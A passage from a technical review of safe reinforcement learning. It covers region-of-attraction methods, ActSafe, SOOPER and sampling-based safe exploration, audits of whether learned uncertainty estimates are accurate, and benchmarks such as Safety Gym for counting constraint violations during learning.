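When a system moves through many states, each action must also leave it in a state it can recover from. The region of attraction is the set of states from which a controller brings the system back to its target. Engineers can find part of this region with a Lyapunov function v(x), a quantity that behaves like energy. If v falls at every step from any state where v(x) ≤ c, a system that starts in that set of states stays in it.

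Suppose a controller should bring x to zero, and the model predicts only that the size of the next value is at most 0.5|x| + 0.25x². This bound is smaller than |x| whenever |x| is below 2, so the controller is safe in that range. If new data reduce the uncertain term to 0.1x², the safe range widens to |x| below 5.

*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) describes an algorithm that learns a system's region of attraction through experiments that, with high probability, stay inside it. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) also improve the policy as they learn the region. They start from a safe policy and a Gaussian process model, and prove that the estimated region lies inside the true one and that the chosen experiments keep the system inside the true region. The proof assumes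 a known bound on the complexity of the model's error.

The method is hard to use on a real machine. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that it needs a manual reset of the system at every time step and that it divides the states into a grid.

### ActSafe: explore first, then pursue the reward

ActSafe applies the same idea to whole policies, using a budget d for expected cost as in a constrained Markov decision process. The agent learns a dynamics model and treats as plausible every model within β standard deviations of its mean prediction. In the practical version, a policy π counts as safe if its expected cost stays within the budget under the worst plausible model f:

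max over f of J_c(π, f) ≤ d

For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores the reward and chooses the safe policy that leads to the most uncertain states. The new data rule out some of the worst models, so more policies pass the safety test. After these episodes, the agent starts to maximise its return.

An agent that pursues reward from the start may never test the edge of its safe set. If the policy with the highest return in the set is well away from the edge, the agent has no reason to go near it, and so would not find a much better policy just beyond it. For this reason, As and colleagues have their agent explore without reward.

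With probability at least 1 − δ, the method provably keeps the expected cost of every episode within the budget and, after enough exploration, returns a final policy whose return is within ε of the best the agent could reach by expanding its safe set. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, smooth dynamics of bounded complexity and a safe policy to start from. The number of exploration episodes required grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies it by at least a million.

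### SOOPER: hand over before the budget runs out

Wendl and colleagues object that an agent may perform arbitrarily badly while it explores without reward. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a fallback policy that is cautious but mediocre, trained in a simulator or on recorded data. A second policy, the learner, tries to do better. At each step of a real run, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds up the cost of the run so far.
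2. It takes the learner's proposed action and forecasts the cost of carrying it out and following the fallback policy from then on.
3. If the sum is below the budget, the machine carries out the learner's action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

Suppose the budget is 1 and 0.4 has already been used. If the forecast is 0.5, the total is 0.9 and the learner continues. If the forecast is 0.7, the total is 1.1 and the learner has to hand over to the fallback policy. The learner may therefore visit places the fallback policy would avoid, as long as enough of the budget is left for the fallback policy to finish the run.

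The forecast is deliberately pessimistic. It is the expected discounted sum of c + λσ, where c is the cost of each step and σ is the model's epistemic uncertainty. The proof of safety requires a very large λ. With γ = 0.99, seven state components, and costs and kernel values of at most 1, λ is about 361β/s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise in the dynamics. An uncertainty of s/100 would then add about 3.6β to the forecast at every step, more than the largest possible cost. Wendl and colleagues treat λ as an adjustable setting in their experiments. On a cart-pole task, raising it made the agent keep to its budget more reliably, with little loss of return.

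The learner trains on runs simulated with the dynamics model. Each run ends when the fallback policy would take over, and its last reward is a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would earn from there. If the estimate is 3 and the learner can find a route that stays within the budget and earns 5, training favours that route. If no route within the budget earns more than the estimate, the learner loses no reward by handing over.

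This turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one, so any standard algorithm can train the learner. Wendl and colleagues add a bonus for uncertainty to the reward to make the learner explore. In tests where they let simulated runs continue past the handover, the learner received no signal that it had triggered the fallback policy and didn't reach the best safe performance. When runs ended at the handover, handovers became rarer as training went on.

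Their two theorems both assume that the noise is Gaussian, that the designer knows how fast the dynamics, reward and cost can change, and that the dynamics have a known complexity bound. They also assume that the model's stated margins of error contain the truth and that the fallback policy meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. With probability 1 − δ, the expected cost then stays within the budget in every episode. The regret over N episodes, measured against the best safe policy, is at most proportional to Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ is the information gain. This bound guarantees that the average loss per episode tends to zero if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N. Very smooth systems meet this condition, but rougher ones may not.

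### Checking every sampled model at once

Vignola and colleagues consider the penalties in earlier methods too cautious and the exploration bonuses too hard to tune. Their algorithm draws several complete functions from the Gaussian process, each a possible version of the dynamics. The policy must keep its expected cost slightly below the budget in all of them.

The delivery robot's five models give an average chance of a wet floor of 0.1, and the highest prediction is 0.2. Suppose the robot is allowed at most 0.15 collisions per trip. It could drive at 1.25 under the average prediction but not under the highest, so it stays at 0.5 until more data lower the highest prediction. After each episode, the algorithm clips any part of a sampled function that falls outside the Gaussian process's margins of error, so the samples become more alike and the safety constraint becomes less restrictive.

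The guarantee holds only if at least one sample is very close to the true dynamics, which can require a very large number of samples. For a system with two state components, B = 2, and a 5 per cent chance that a random function stays within the required distance of zero, 95 per cent confidence requires about 65,000 samples. Vignola and colleagues call this a worst-case figure and used 30 samples in their experiments with Gaussian processes.

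They also replace the exploration bonus with a constraint that the total uncertainty along the predicted run must exceed a threshold. If the policy with the highest return already meets this constraint, the agent follows it. If no safe policy can meet it, the agent has little left to learn, so it stops exploring and maximises its return.

If the noise is Gaussian, the complexity bound is correct and some initial policy keeps its cost below the budget by a margin, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every episode is safe. Under two further smoothness conditions, exploration ends after a finite number of episodes, and the final policy is within ε of the best policy that the agent can reach from the initial one through a continuous series of safe policies.

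### How the three methods differ

| | ActSafe | SOOPER | Sampling-Based Safe RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it enforces the budget | Worst plausible model | Pessimistic forecast and handover | Every sampled model |
| How it explores | Separate phase without reward | Bonus for uncertainty | Minimum uncertainty per run |
| Guarantee on return | Final policy | Total over all episodes | Final policy |

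With neural networks, As and colleagues approximate ActSafe's worst plausible model with a penalty like MOPO's. SOOPER's penalty is an upper bound on that worst case, so it can be more cautious. The sampling method avoids the penalty, but with few samples it may miss the worst plausible model. SOOPER has the separate advantage that its learner can use a policy that would exceed the budget on its own, because the fallback policy steps in.

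SOOPER is also the only one of the three with a guarantee about performance during learning. Its regret bound compares the agent with the best safe policy overall, while the guarantees for the other two compare the final policy only with policies the agent can reach from its starting point. The sampling method pursues reward from the first episode, but its theorems don't limit how much return it loses before exploration ends.

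### Results in simulation

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. ActSafe incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration. Cost was incurred both by a version that relied on the mean prediction and by an exploration method without safety constraints. ActSafe then earned less reward than either.

In five runs of each task, Vignola and colleagues' method also stayed within its budget in every episode. Checking only the mean model again led to violations. On the pendulum, their method learned faster than versions of ActSafe that spent the first three or five episodes exploring. In these tests, they drew a new random model at every step instead of keeping whole functions, a shortcut that the proofs don't cover.

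For larger problems, all three groups replace Gaussian processes with ensembles of neural networks. ActSafe controlled robots in Safety Gym from camera images, over ten runs per task, and broke the limits much less than CPO and two methods based on learned models. It received slightly less reward than LAMBDA, one of those two methods. The comparison leaves out a warm-up of 200,000 steps, less than 5 per cent of the data, in which As and colleagues didn't require safety. They liken the warm-up to supervised practice. In three harder tasks where the agent received a reward only at the goal, ActSafe clearly outperformed a version that pursued reward from the start, and exceeded its budget once.

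Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies in simulators with the wrong physics, such as a pole of the wrong length, and then let SOOPER learn with the correct physics. Over five runs on each of five tasks, SOOPER stayed within its cost budget throughout and matched or beat every other method that did so. The other methods tested were SAILR, which also switches to a backup policy, and two standard methods for limiting expected cost. The costs are averages over batches of 128 simulated runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the budget.

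A good fallback policy also speeds up learning. In one test, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the target that a robot had to reach. SOOPER, using a fallback policy trained on the larger target, learned faster than SAILR, using a backup that only braked. Both started from the same trained policy and stayed within the budget. Two other agents, whose own policies started from scratch, didn't learn the task in 200 episodes.

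Vignola and colleagues compared their method with SOOPER on five tasks, with 25 runs of each. Their method stayed within the budget in every episode and earned higher returns than the safe alternatives. They built SOOPER's fallback policy from their own method's offline training. That makes the comparison even, but a fallback policy designed for SOOPER might have done better.

### A race car at 60 Hz

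Both groups also let a remote-controlled race car learn on a real track. The car had to reach a goal behind an obstacle of tyres. Its controller chose steering and throttle 60 times a second, despite delays in the motors and position measurements.

SOOPER started with a fallback policy from a physics simulator. Over five runs, it ended with roughly twice the fallback policy's reward and stayed within its budget throughout. It also improved safely when Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback policy on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving instead.

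Vignola and colleagues gave their method 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy, then let it learn for 75 episodes in each of three runs. The agent used an ensemble of five models and improved on its starting policy without exceeding the budget. A version that checked only the average prediction had higher costs.

These are encouraging results on hardware that is difficult to control, but neither group tested a competing published method on the car. Vignola and colleagues also state that their theorems don't cover the neural-network version. Cost was based on collision energy, and their budget of 15 allowed the car to brush against the tyres.

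### How far can the safe region grow?

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study the limits of expansion. Their feasible zone combines the safe action sets of all states. They judge safety using an uncertain model, which lists every next state each action might lead to.

Their algorithm alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and collecting data throughout that zone, which it uses to remove from the model any possible next state that the data contradict. A better model allows a larger zone, which provides more data. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. The process stops at an equilibrium, where neither the zone nor the model can improve the other.

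They also prove that the zone cannot expand without some assumption of continuity. The agent can collect data only inside the zone, so it needs a rule for applying that data outside it. Their rule is a Lipschitz assumption about the next state, with constant L.

If the delivery robot knew that its clearance changes by at most 2 metres per unit of speed, it could conclude from one trip at speed 0.1, with a clearance of 0.8 metres, that every speed up to 0.5 is safe. If it assumed 4 metres per unit, it would have to go through 0.3, 0.4 and 0.45, approaching 0.5 in ever smaller steps. If it assumed 1 metre, it would conclude that 0.9 was safe and hit the wall. If it assumed 10 metres and could set its speed only in steps of 0.1, it would never get past 0.1, because the first trip would show only that speeds up to 0.18 are safe.

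Yang and colleagues found the same sudden stop in a simple system with a position, a speed and an adjustable acceleration. The table gives the share of the true feasible zone that the agent found:

| Assumed L | Rounds of expansion | Share found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 (exact) | 8 | 100 |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100 |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08 |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84 |

Overestimating L by about 16 per cent was enough to stop almost all expansion. The change is probably so abrupt because states in this test lie on a grid with whole-number coordinates, so the distance between two states can be 1.41 or 2 but nothing in between. At L = 2, many next states that the data had ruled out become possible again.

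With the default settings, the agent found about 52 per cent of the feasible zone for a pendulum and 95.78 per cent for a simple vehicle steering around an obstacle. It broke no limits in any task. The tests had no randomness and at most three state components, and the algorithm has to go through every combination of state and action.

Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high estimate of L and lowering it until the agent can make progress, without going below the true value. This advice is hard to follow when nobody knows the true value. Engineers can estimate L from recorded data, but the data may not include the steepest change.

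### A safe start, resets and average harm

The initial safe policy can come from a simulator, if its errors are small enough for the designer to bound, or from records of a cautious human or controller. If neither is available, the agent collects its first data without protection, as in ActSafe's warm-up. The agent's initial knowledge also affects how much of the feasible zone it finds. When Yang and colleagues removed almost all of the region in which the agent knew the true model, it found only 0.04 per cent of the zone.

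All three recent methods also assume that the agent learns in episodes and returns to a starting state after each one. On the race track, this means bringing the car back. A robot that works continuously has no such break and no obvious time to renew its budget. Both Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues describe learning without resets as an open problem.

The most serious limitation is that "safe" here refers only to expected cost, a problem critics see in any budget for average harm. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 0.15 collisions per trip and knows that only wet floors cause them. It starts at a speed of 0.5 and sees the condition of the floor on every trip. After about 144 trips, it would typically estimate the risk at a speed of 1.25 to be 0.1 ± 0.05, and it could then speed up. It would collide on every wet floor from then on, and all three safety theorems would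 still hold.

Yang and colleagues avoid this by applying the limit to every state, but only in a world without randomness. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows for an agent that may slip or skid. A state counts as completely safe if it is within the limit and the agent can reach it, and return from it to the initial safe set, without entering unsafe states. The agent uses a Gaussian process to learn where the limit lies, but it must know the probabilities of slipping in advance. The full method covers a finite set of states, and a relaxed version covers continuous ones.

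## Whether learned uncertainty estimates match reality

Four of the six views depend on the agent's own estimate of its uncertainty. An agent that judges actions by their worst outcomes needs a critic that accurately estimates the lower tail of returns. A cautious or curious agent needs models whose predictions differ where they are wrong. A learned safety filter needs a margin as wide as its model's errors. The proofs about extending safe behaviour assume that the true values lie within the model's margins.

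Uncertainty estimates need separate tests for ranking, size and usefulness for decisions, because an estimate can pass one and fail another. Suppose the delivery robot's model estimates likely errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 in its predicted returns at three speeds, and the real errors are 1, 2 and 5. The model ranks the speeds correctly, but its error estimates are ten times too small. An estimate of the wrong size can still lead to the right decision. If a critic estimates the wet-floor return at speed 1.25 as −30 instead of −50, a robot that uses CVaR at α = 0.1 to choose between speeds 1.25 and 0.25 will still pick 0.25.

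### An audit of learned return distributions

Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested whether the risks that distributional critics estimate are real. The audit covered 33 training runs of C51, IQN and an earlier quantile method, QR-DQN, on three miniature Atari games. The agents chose from a short list of discrete moves, so the audit did not test an actor searching a continuous range of actions.

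Prasad looked for states where the critic predicted a risk trade-off between its two best actions. The measure is the average distance between the two return distributions, quantile by quantile, minus the difference between their means. It is zero if one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. For the delivery robot at speeds 0.25 and 1.25, the worst tenth of returns differ by 50 and the rest differ by 10 in the opposite direction. The average distance is 14 and the means differ by 4, so the measure is 10. The measure is zero for driving at 0.25 and standing still, because driving at 0.25 never does worse.

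To measure the true distributions, Prasad saved copies of the simulator in 49 states per run. For each of the two actions, Prasad ran 2,000 rollouts from a saved copy, taking that action first and then following the agent's policy for up to 1,000 steps. Prasad counted a claim as refuted if the claimed gap exceeded the 97.5th percentile of gaps resampled from these rollouts, and as confirmed if the measured gap was larger than chance would produce between two halves of the rollouts for a single action.

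Two earlier versions of the audit gave convincing but wrong answers. In one, copying the simulator also copied its random number generator, so every rollout replayed the same future and no risk looked real. The other used 200 rollouts and a fixed threshold of 0.05. With that many rollouts, two samples from the same distribution could differ by about 0.22 by chance, so this version "confirmed" two thirds of the claims.

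The table gives the percentage of each algorithm's strongest claims, those in the top 2 per cent of its ranking, that the final audit refuted:

| Algorithm | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84 | 84 | 66 |
| C51 | 81 | 95 | 57 |
| IQN | 64 | 79 | 40 |

After correcting for the number of tests, the audit did not confirm a trade-off between risk and reward in any of the 1,617 states. In a fifth of the Breakout states where QR-DQN's critic predicted the strongest trade-offs, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 futures had the same return.

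To check that the audit could detect real risk, Prasad built a corridor where the agent chooses at each step between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and a gamble with the same average reward. The agent can observe the size of every gamble. QR-DQN learned these risks well, with a correlation of 0.92 between claimed and true gaps, and the audit confirmed every real trade-off. In a version with much smaller gambles, the audit confirmed 96 to 100 per cent of the real trade-offs at each gamble size.

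### Invented risks and real ones

The refutation rates are high partly because they are for the largest claims. Picking the largest of many noisy claims selects the largest errors, just as an actor finds the actions its critic overrates. When Prasad randomly shuffled each QR-DQN agent's claims among its audited states, the audit refuted 81 per cent of the largest ones, compared with 79 per cent before. If the critics' claims had matched where the risks were, the audit should have refuted fewer of them before shuffling than after, but the two rates were nearly the same.

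The games also seem to contain almost no real trade-offs larger than 0.07, roughly the smallest size the audit could detect. The results are therefore strong evidence that critics predict risks that don't exist, but weak evidence about whether they miss real ones. A robot on a floor that may be wet faces a large, real trade-off, so its critic might do better than those in the games, particularly if the robot's sensors can detect signs of water.

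Prasad also tested whether QR-DQN's CVaR estimates led to the right choice of action in states where one action clearly had the better true CVaR. Such states need not involve a trade-off between risk and average return, because one action can be better at every quantile. At α = 0.1, choosing by estimated CVaR picked the safer action in 81 per cent of the Breakout states where QR-DQN had predicted the most risk, compared with 44 per cent when choosing by the estimated average. In Seaquest, CVaR was right in only 34 per cent of such states and the average in 63 per cent. In Asterix, CVaR was right about half the time. Each figure comes from only 27 to 35 states. Prasad found nothing that would show a user in advance whether to trust the critic.

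The false claims were present after 500,000 steps of training and remained after three million, although the score nearly doubled. The claims differed between agents trained from different random seeds, which suggests that training noise produced them. When the agent was trained to maximise CVaR, 88 to 98 per cent of the strongest claims were still refuted. An ensemble of five critics lowered this share from 95 to 57 per cent in Asterix but barely changed it in Seaquest.

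Prasad then tried recalibration, which adjusts an estimate's size using recorded outcomes. In the corridors, it corrected the sizes and kept nearly all the real trade-offs. In the games, it reduced false claims only by shrinking the largest to between 12 and 22 per cent of their original size, and the recalibrated estimates showed no real trade-offs. Recalibration changes only an estimate's scale, so it can't add information that the critic never learned.

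### Critics for continuous actions

A smaller test with continuous actions, reported in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), showed different errors. It compared critics' predictions with the returns of fixed policies on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For three distributional critics, the interval that should contain 80 per cent of returns contained 0 to 5 per cent. Their predicted averages were too low by 50 to 88, several times the true spread, because training used the lower of two critics' estimates. Once the error in the averages was removed, the intervals contained 92 to 97 per cent of returns, because the critics overstated the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.

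Both errors make the lower tail look worse than it is. If they were equal for every action, they wouldn't change which action has the best estimated CVaR, but they would matter when comparing the CVaR with a fixed limit. The test didn't compare actions in the same state, so it doesn't show whether the errors would change a decision.

Estimates of harm have the opposite bias. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) notes that the usual updates tend to underestimate cost. A policy that looks for low-cost actions will favour those whose cost its critic has underestimated.

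An agent can choose the best policy even when its estimate of the tail of the return distribution is fairly inaccurate. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained five critics six times each on a small risk-sensitive problem. C51 had a tail error of 1.3 and IQN had one of 5.3, and both found the policy with the best CVaR every time. Two flow critics with errors of about 8 found it in five of six runs, while another with an error of about 48 never did. How much error an agent can tolerate depends on how much its options differ in CVaR.

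### A world model that ranks errors well but understates them

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* trains a robot's policy inside a learned simulator and subtracts the disagreement among five predictors from the reward. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) rebuilt that method's dynamics model and also tested the released version, using ten 20-second recordings of a four-legged robot.

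Disagreement ranked the errors very well. Over 100 predicted steps, the length of the method's own imagined runs, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Errors grow with time, so counting steps also ranks them to some extent, but disagreement ranked them better.

The stated spread was far too small. If it had been right and the errors were Gaussian, 68 per cent of errors would have fallen within one standard deviation. At 100 steps, only 4.6 per cent did. To reach 68 per cent, the spread would have had to be 31 times as large at 100 steps, and 6.6 times as large even one step ahead.

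Singh found three causes:

- Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the predictors share, for example because the network is unable to represent some part of the robot's motion. This helps explain why the spread is too small even at one step.
- The five predictors share most of their network, and 89 per cent of each one's parameters are identical to the others'. In models that Singh trained, fully separate predictors reduced the ratio of error to spread by a factor of about two.
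- After each step, the released code feeds the average prediction back to all five predictors. Their disagreement therefore starts afresh from a shared history, while the error keeps growing. Letting each predictor continue from its own prediction raised coverage at 100 steps from 4.6 to 33 per cent.

Singh also found a fault in the predicted noise, which the method reports but doesn't use in its penalty. Unlike PETS, the robotic world model draws a sample from its prediction and charges the squared error of that sample, which on average is

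(μ − y)² + σ²

where y is the true value. This is smallest when σ is zero, whatever the real noise. If the real standard deviation is 2 and μ is exactly right, predicting σ = 2 gives an average loss of 8 and predicting σ = 0 gives 4. A user who read the low predicted noise as evidence of a predictable world would be misled.

Recalibration worked better here than in the games, because disagreement already ranked the errors well. Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each prediction length on nine recordings and tested it on the tenth. This brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to the target of 68 per cent at every length. At 100 steps, however, only 84 per cent of errors fell within two standard deviations, rather than 95 per cent, because large errors were more common than in a Gaussian distribution. For models tested on recordings outside their training data, the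 multipliers brought coverage near its target in 72 of 180 checks.

The evidence comes from one robot with one gait, and nobody recorded which data trained the released model. Singh didn't train any policies, so the experiment doesn't show how much uncertainty estimates of the wrong size harm the robot's behaviour.

### Imagined runs that drift back to familiar states

Agents that learn from camera images usually compress each image into an internal, or latent, state and predict how that state will change. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied two versions of the best-known model of this kind, from the Dreamer family of agents. They used four simulated control tasks, with five training runs each, and measured uncertainty by how much five predictors disagreed.

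Imagined runs of 50 steps started from the states with the lowest and the highest disagreement. A decoder translated each latent state into body positions for comparison with a simulator carrying out the same actions. In runs from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen in runs from familiar ones, while the error in the body positions kept growing. The imagined runs also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator.

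Berger and colleagues attribute this to predictions drifting towards latent states that are common in the training data. For example, the delivery robot's models might predict that it drives onto an unfamiliar ramp and, a few steps later, is back in its usual corridor. All five models are well trained on the corridor, so their predictions agree there. A penalty on disagreement would apply to the first few steps and miss the rest. A trained agent spends much of its time in rewarding states, so the common states may also be rewarding ones. In that case, the errors make the plan look better than it is.

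The evidence for the pull comes from two-dimensional pictures of the runs and is weaker than the evidence for the growing error. In the same type of picture, a low-dimensional ensemble that predicts a robot's joint positions directly became visibly unstable when started from an unfamiliar state, and its uncertainty was high.

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) studied a different image-based model, which predicts how a pusher moves a T-shaped block. Its disagreement kept rising over 50 imagined steps, without the same drift. But the rank correlation between disagreement and true error fell from 0.56 at one step to 0.22 by the fifteenth, so disagreement became less useful for long plans.

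### A floor that turns slippery

The same model had a more worrying failure when Khan and Šiljak changed the environment after training. On a slippery floor, the physical error of its one-step predictions rose to 2.8 times its usual level, while disagreement fell by 23 per cent. Changing only the lighting raised disagreement by 13 per cent, more than any physical change did.

Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to the predictors having learned to make little use of motion. Each predictor receives three recent frames, enough to show how the block is moving. When they replaced the earlier frames with copies of the latest one, which removed all signs of motion, the error hardly changed. The training data contained only one level of friction, so the predictors could do well without learning how the block responds to a push. On the slippery floor, they all made the same mistake, so there was no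 disagreement between their predictions.

More predictors of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Comparing each prediction with what the camera then shows does reveal the change, since the difference doubled on the slippery floor. The robot can measure this difference only after it acts, so the measurement can trigger a fallback policy but can't penalise imagined steps. The test used three predictors with much less training than the released model, although the released model also ignored motion.

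Disagreement can also be a poor guide to prediction error when actions are unfamiliar. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.68 between disagreement and later prediction error when a trained policy chose the actions, but only 0.03 when the actions were random. Adding a measure of distance from the training data improved the ranking slightly for that model and made it slightly worse for two others. An optimiser that searches a continuous range is likely to propose unfamiliar actions, so the 0.03 correlation may be more relevant to planning.

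In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 uncertainty measures on four image-based models. When they replaced the actions in imagined runs with random ones, many of the measures barely rose and some fell. Their alternative trains the model to output an amount of evidence, S, for each transition, and defines doubt as 2/(2 + S), so doubt is 0.5 when S is 2 and 0.01 when S is 198. Training pushes S towards zero except where observed transitions support a higher value. This measure rose under random actions in every simulated control task they tested. On three such tasks, dropping the fifth of imagined steps with the highest doubt reduced the average error by up to 23 per cent among steps equally far ahead. These experiments tested detection and ranking, and they don't show that a doubt of 0.5 corresponds to any particular size of error.

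### Robot policies that generate actions from noise

Many recent robots use large policies that learn from demonstrations. These policies produce continuous actions by flow matching, which follows a learned velocity from random noise to an action. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a policy on the same data in different orders. They measured how much the two copies' velocities differed between noise and action, weighting later steps more heavily.

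For three such policies, the rank correlation between low uncertainty and success on a task was between 0.44 and 0.71. Römer and colleagues call this calibration, but a rank correlation tests only the order of the estimates. When used to detect failures, the uncertainty measure had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged) of 72 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the best alternative. It did not flag 81 per cent of successes, which implies that it flagged only about 63 per cent of failures.

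The estimate was more useful for choosing what to learn. On three real tasks, Römer and colleagues asked for demonstrations where uncertainty was highest. After 150 demonstrations, the robot's average success rate was 47 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the next best selection method. An error here wastes a demonstration, which is less serious than a missed alarm that could let the robot damage something.

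Other researchers are trying to estimate uncertainty without a second policy. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) estimates how the action would vary across plausible network weights, and *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) derives a measure from the shape of the velocity field.

### How much accuracy each method needs

A penalty arguably needs uncertainty estimates mainly to be ranked correctly. If the delivery robot's disagreement were 6.6 times too small, the robot would drive at 1.15 instead of 0.81 with λ = 1. Raising λ to 6.6 would bring the speed back to 0.81. A designer who tunes λ by trial and error makes this correction without knowing the factor.

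A single penalty weight λ can't correct an error whose size varies between states or grows along an imagined run. In MOPO's theory, the penalty only has to cover the next step's error, so Singh's factor of 31 at 100 steps doesn't by itself mean the penalty failed. The drift in *Biased Dreams* is more serious because it removes the penalty from later steps whose starting states are already wrong.

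The evidence for penalties is therefore strongest in low-dimensional models used near their data. Frauenknecht and colleagues show an example where a map of ensemble disagreement closely resembles a map of the model's true error, if the network is flexible enough to learn the dynamics. They also report substantially fewer failures during training with a planning filter that requires the model to be certain along the whole planned path. However, Singh's robot also had a low-dimensional model, so low dimension seems to help uncertainty estimates rank errors more than it helps them match the size of those errors.

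Methods that optimise the tail require more of the critic, which has to estimate a part of the distribution for which it has little data, accurately enough to compare actions. Prasad's results give good reason not to trust these estimates without checking them, although the results come from discrete games. The problem could be worse with continuous actions, because an actor can search for the action whose tail the critic overrates most. It could also be milder, because neighbouring actions often have similar outcomes and the critic's errors on them may cancel in a comparison.

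Safety guarantees depend on the size of the uncertainty estimate being correct. Suppose a filter accepts an action if the predicted clearance is more than two standard deviations above zero. A prediction of 0.2 metres with a stated standard deviation of 0.05 metres passes, since it is four standard deviations above zero. If the real standard deviation is 6.6 times as large and the errors are Gaussian, the chance of a collision is about 27 per cent. The race cars in the experiments on safe expansion stayed within their budgets using neural ensembles, but a theorem that assumes correct margins can't explain that success unless someone has checked the margins.

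Even correct average coverage may not be enough. Suppose 90 per cent of the delivery robot's trips are on dry floors, and its 90 per cent interval contains the return on all of these trips but on none of those on wet floors. The interval has exactly the right coverage, but it is useless for avoiding collisions on wet floors. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the same general point about rare, dangerous cases. It also cites evidence that better calibration can improve planning and exploration, so recalibration is still worth trying where the estimate is somewhat informative.

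### The missing experiment with continuous actions

A continuous-action version of Prasad's audit could answer most of these questions. It would use simulated robots with random hazards of known size, such as slippery patches, some visible to the robot and some hidden. In each saved state, researchers would run thousands of rollouts from the action with the best predicted average, the action with the best predicted CVaR, and several nearby actions. If choosing by CVaR led to better outcomes in the worst rollouts than choosing by the average, this would provide the evidence that tail-based methods now lack. Including the actions an optimiser prefers would show whether optimisation tends to select actions whose predictions are wrong.

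The same saved states could test ensembles by comparing their disagreement with the true error after one step and after many, before and after a change in friction. Researchers would then train policies with four penalties: the original disagreement, a recalibrated version, the original values shuffled among states, and the model's true error. If the shuffled penalty worked as well as the original, ranking states by disagreement would not be helping the policies. If recalibration improved the policies even with λ tuned for each penalty, the size of the disagreement values would matter in practice, as it does in the proofs.

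Prasad's audit used 9.6 million rollouts and cost less than nine dollars in computing time, though a physics simulator would be slower. Rare hazards are difficult to audit because few rollouts contain them. In 2,000 rollouts, a hazard that occurs once in ten trips would appear about 200 times, but one that occurs once in a thousand trips would appear about twice.

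## How often limits are broken during learning, and what preventing it costs

If one floor in ten is wet, limiting the delivery robot's speed to 0.5 lowers its average return from 6.25 to 4. If half the floors are wet, the same limit doesn't lower its return, because its best speed is already 0.25. Both the return lost to a safety limit and the number of violations during learning depend on the task, so comparing methods requires shared tasks and an agreed way of counting harm.

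### The shared test beds

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was the first standard set of tasks for measuring safety during learning. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes its three simulated robots, all with continuous actions. Point can turn and drive forwards or backwards, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. The robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box, in a layout that changes at random for every episode. It must avoid danger areas marked on the floor, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. By default, each step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, so a step spent clipping the edge of a danger area counts the same as one spent driving through the middle.

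Its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), keeps the three robots and adds tasks that reward running and walking robots for moving faster but set a speed limit. In the navigation tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses, leaving a safe region also counts as a cost. The Real-World RL suite of 2020 adds delays, sensor noise and safety constraints to standard simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

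Users of Safety Gym choose how many unsafe steps to allow per episode, and most have settled on 25. Episodes usually last 1,000 steps, so a robot can act unsafely in one step out of 40 and stay within the limit.

### Three ways to count harm

Suppose three versions of the delivery robot each make 1,000 training trips of 1,000 steps, and every step above the speed limit costs 1.

| | Cost per trip | Cost at the end | Total cost | Worst trip |
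|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 100 for the first 300 trips, then 0 | 0 | 30,000 | 100 |
| Robot B | 20 on every trip | 20 | 20,000 | 20 |
| Robot C | 10, except for one trip of 500 | 10 | 10,490 | 500 |

All three finish within a budget of 25, and each does best on one measure. The total amount of speeding matters most if speeding wears out the gearbox, while the worst trip matters most if 500 steps of speeding would burn out the motor. The amount of speeding at the end of training is a sufficient measure only if training happens somewhere that violations do no harm.

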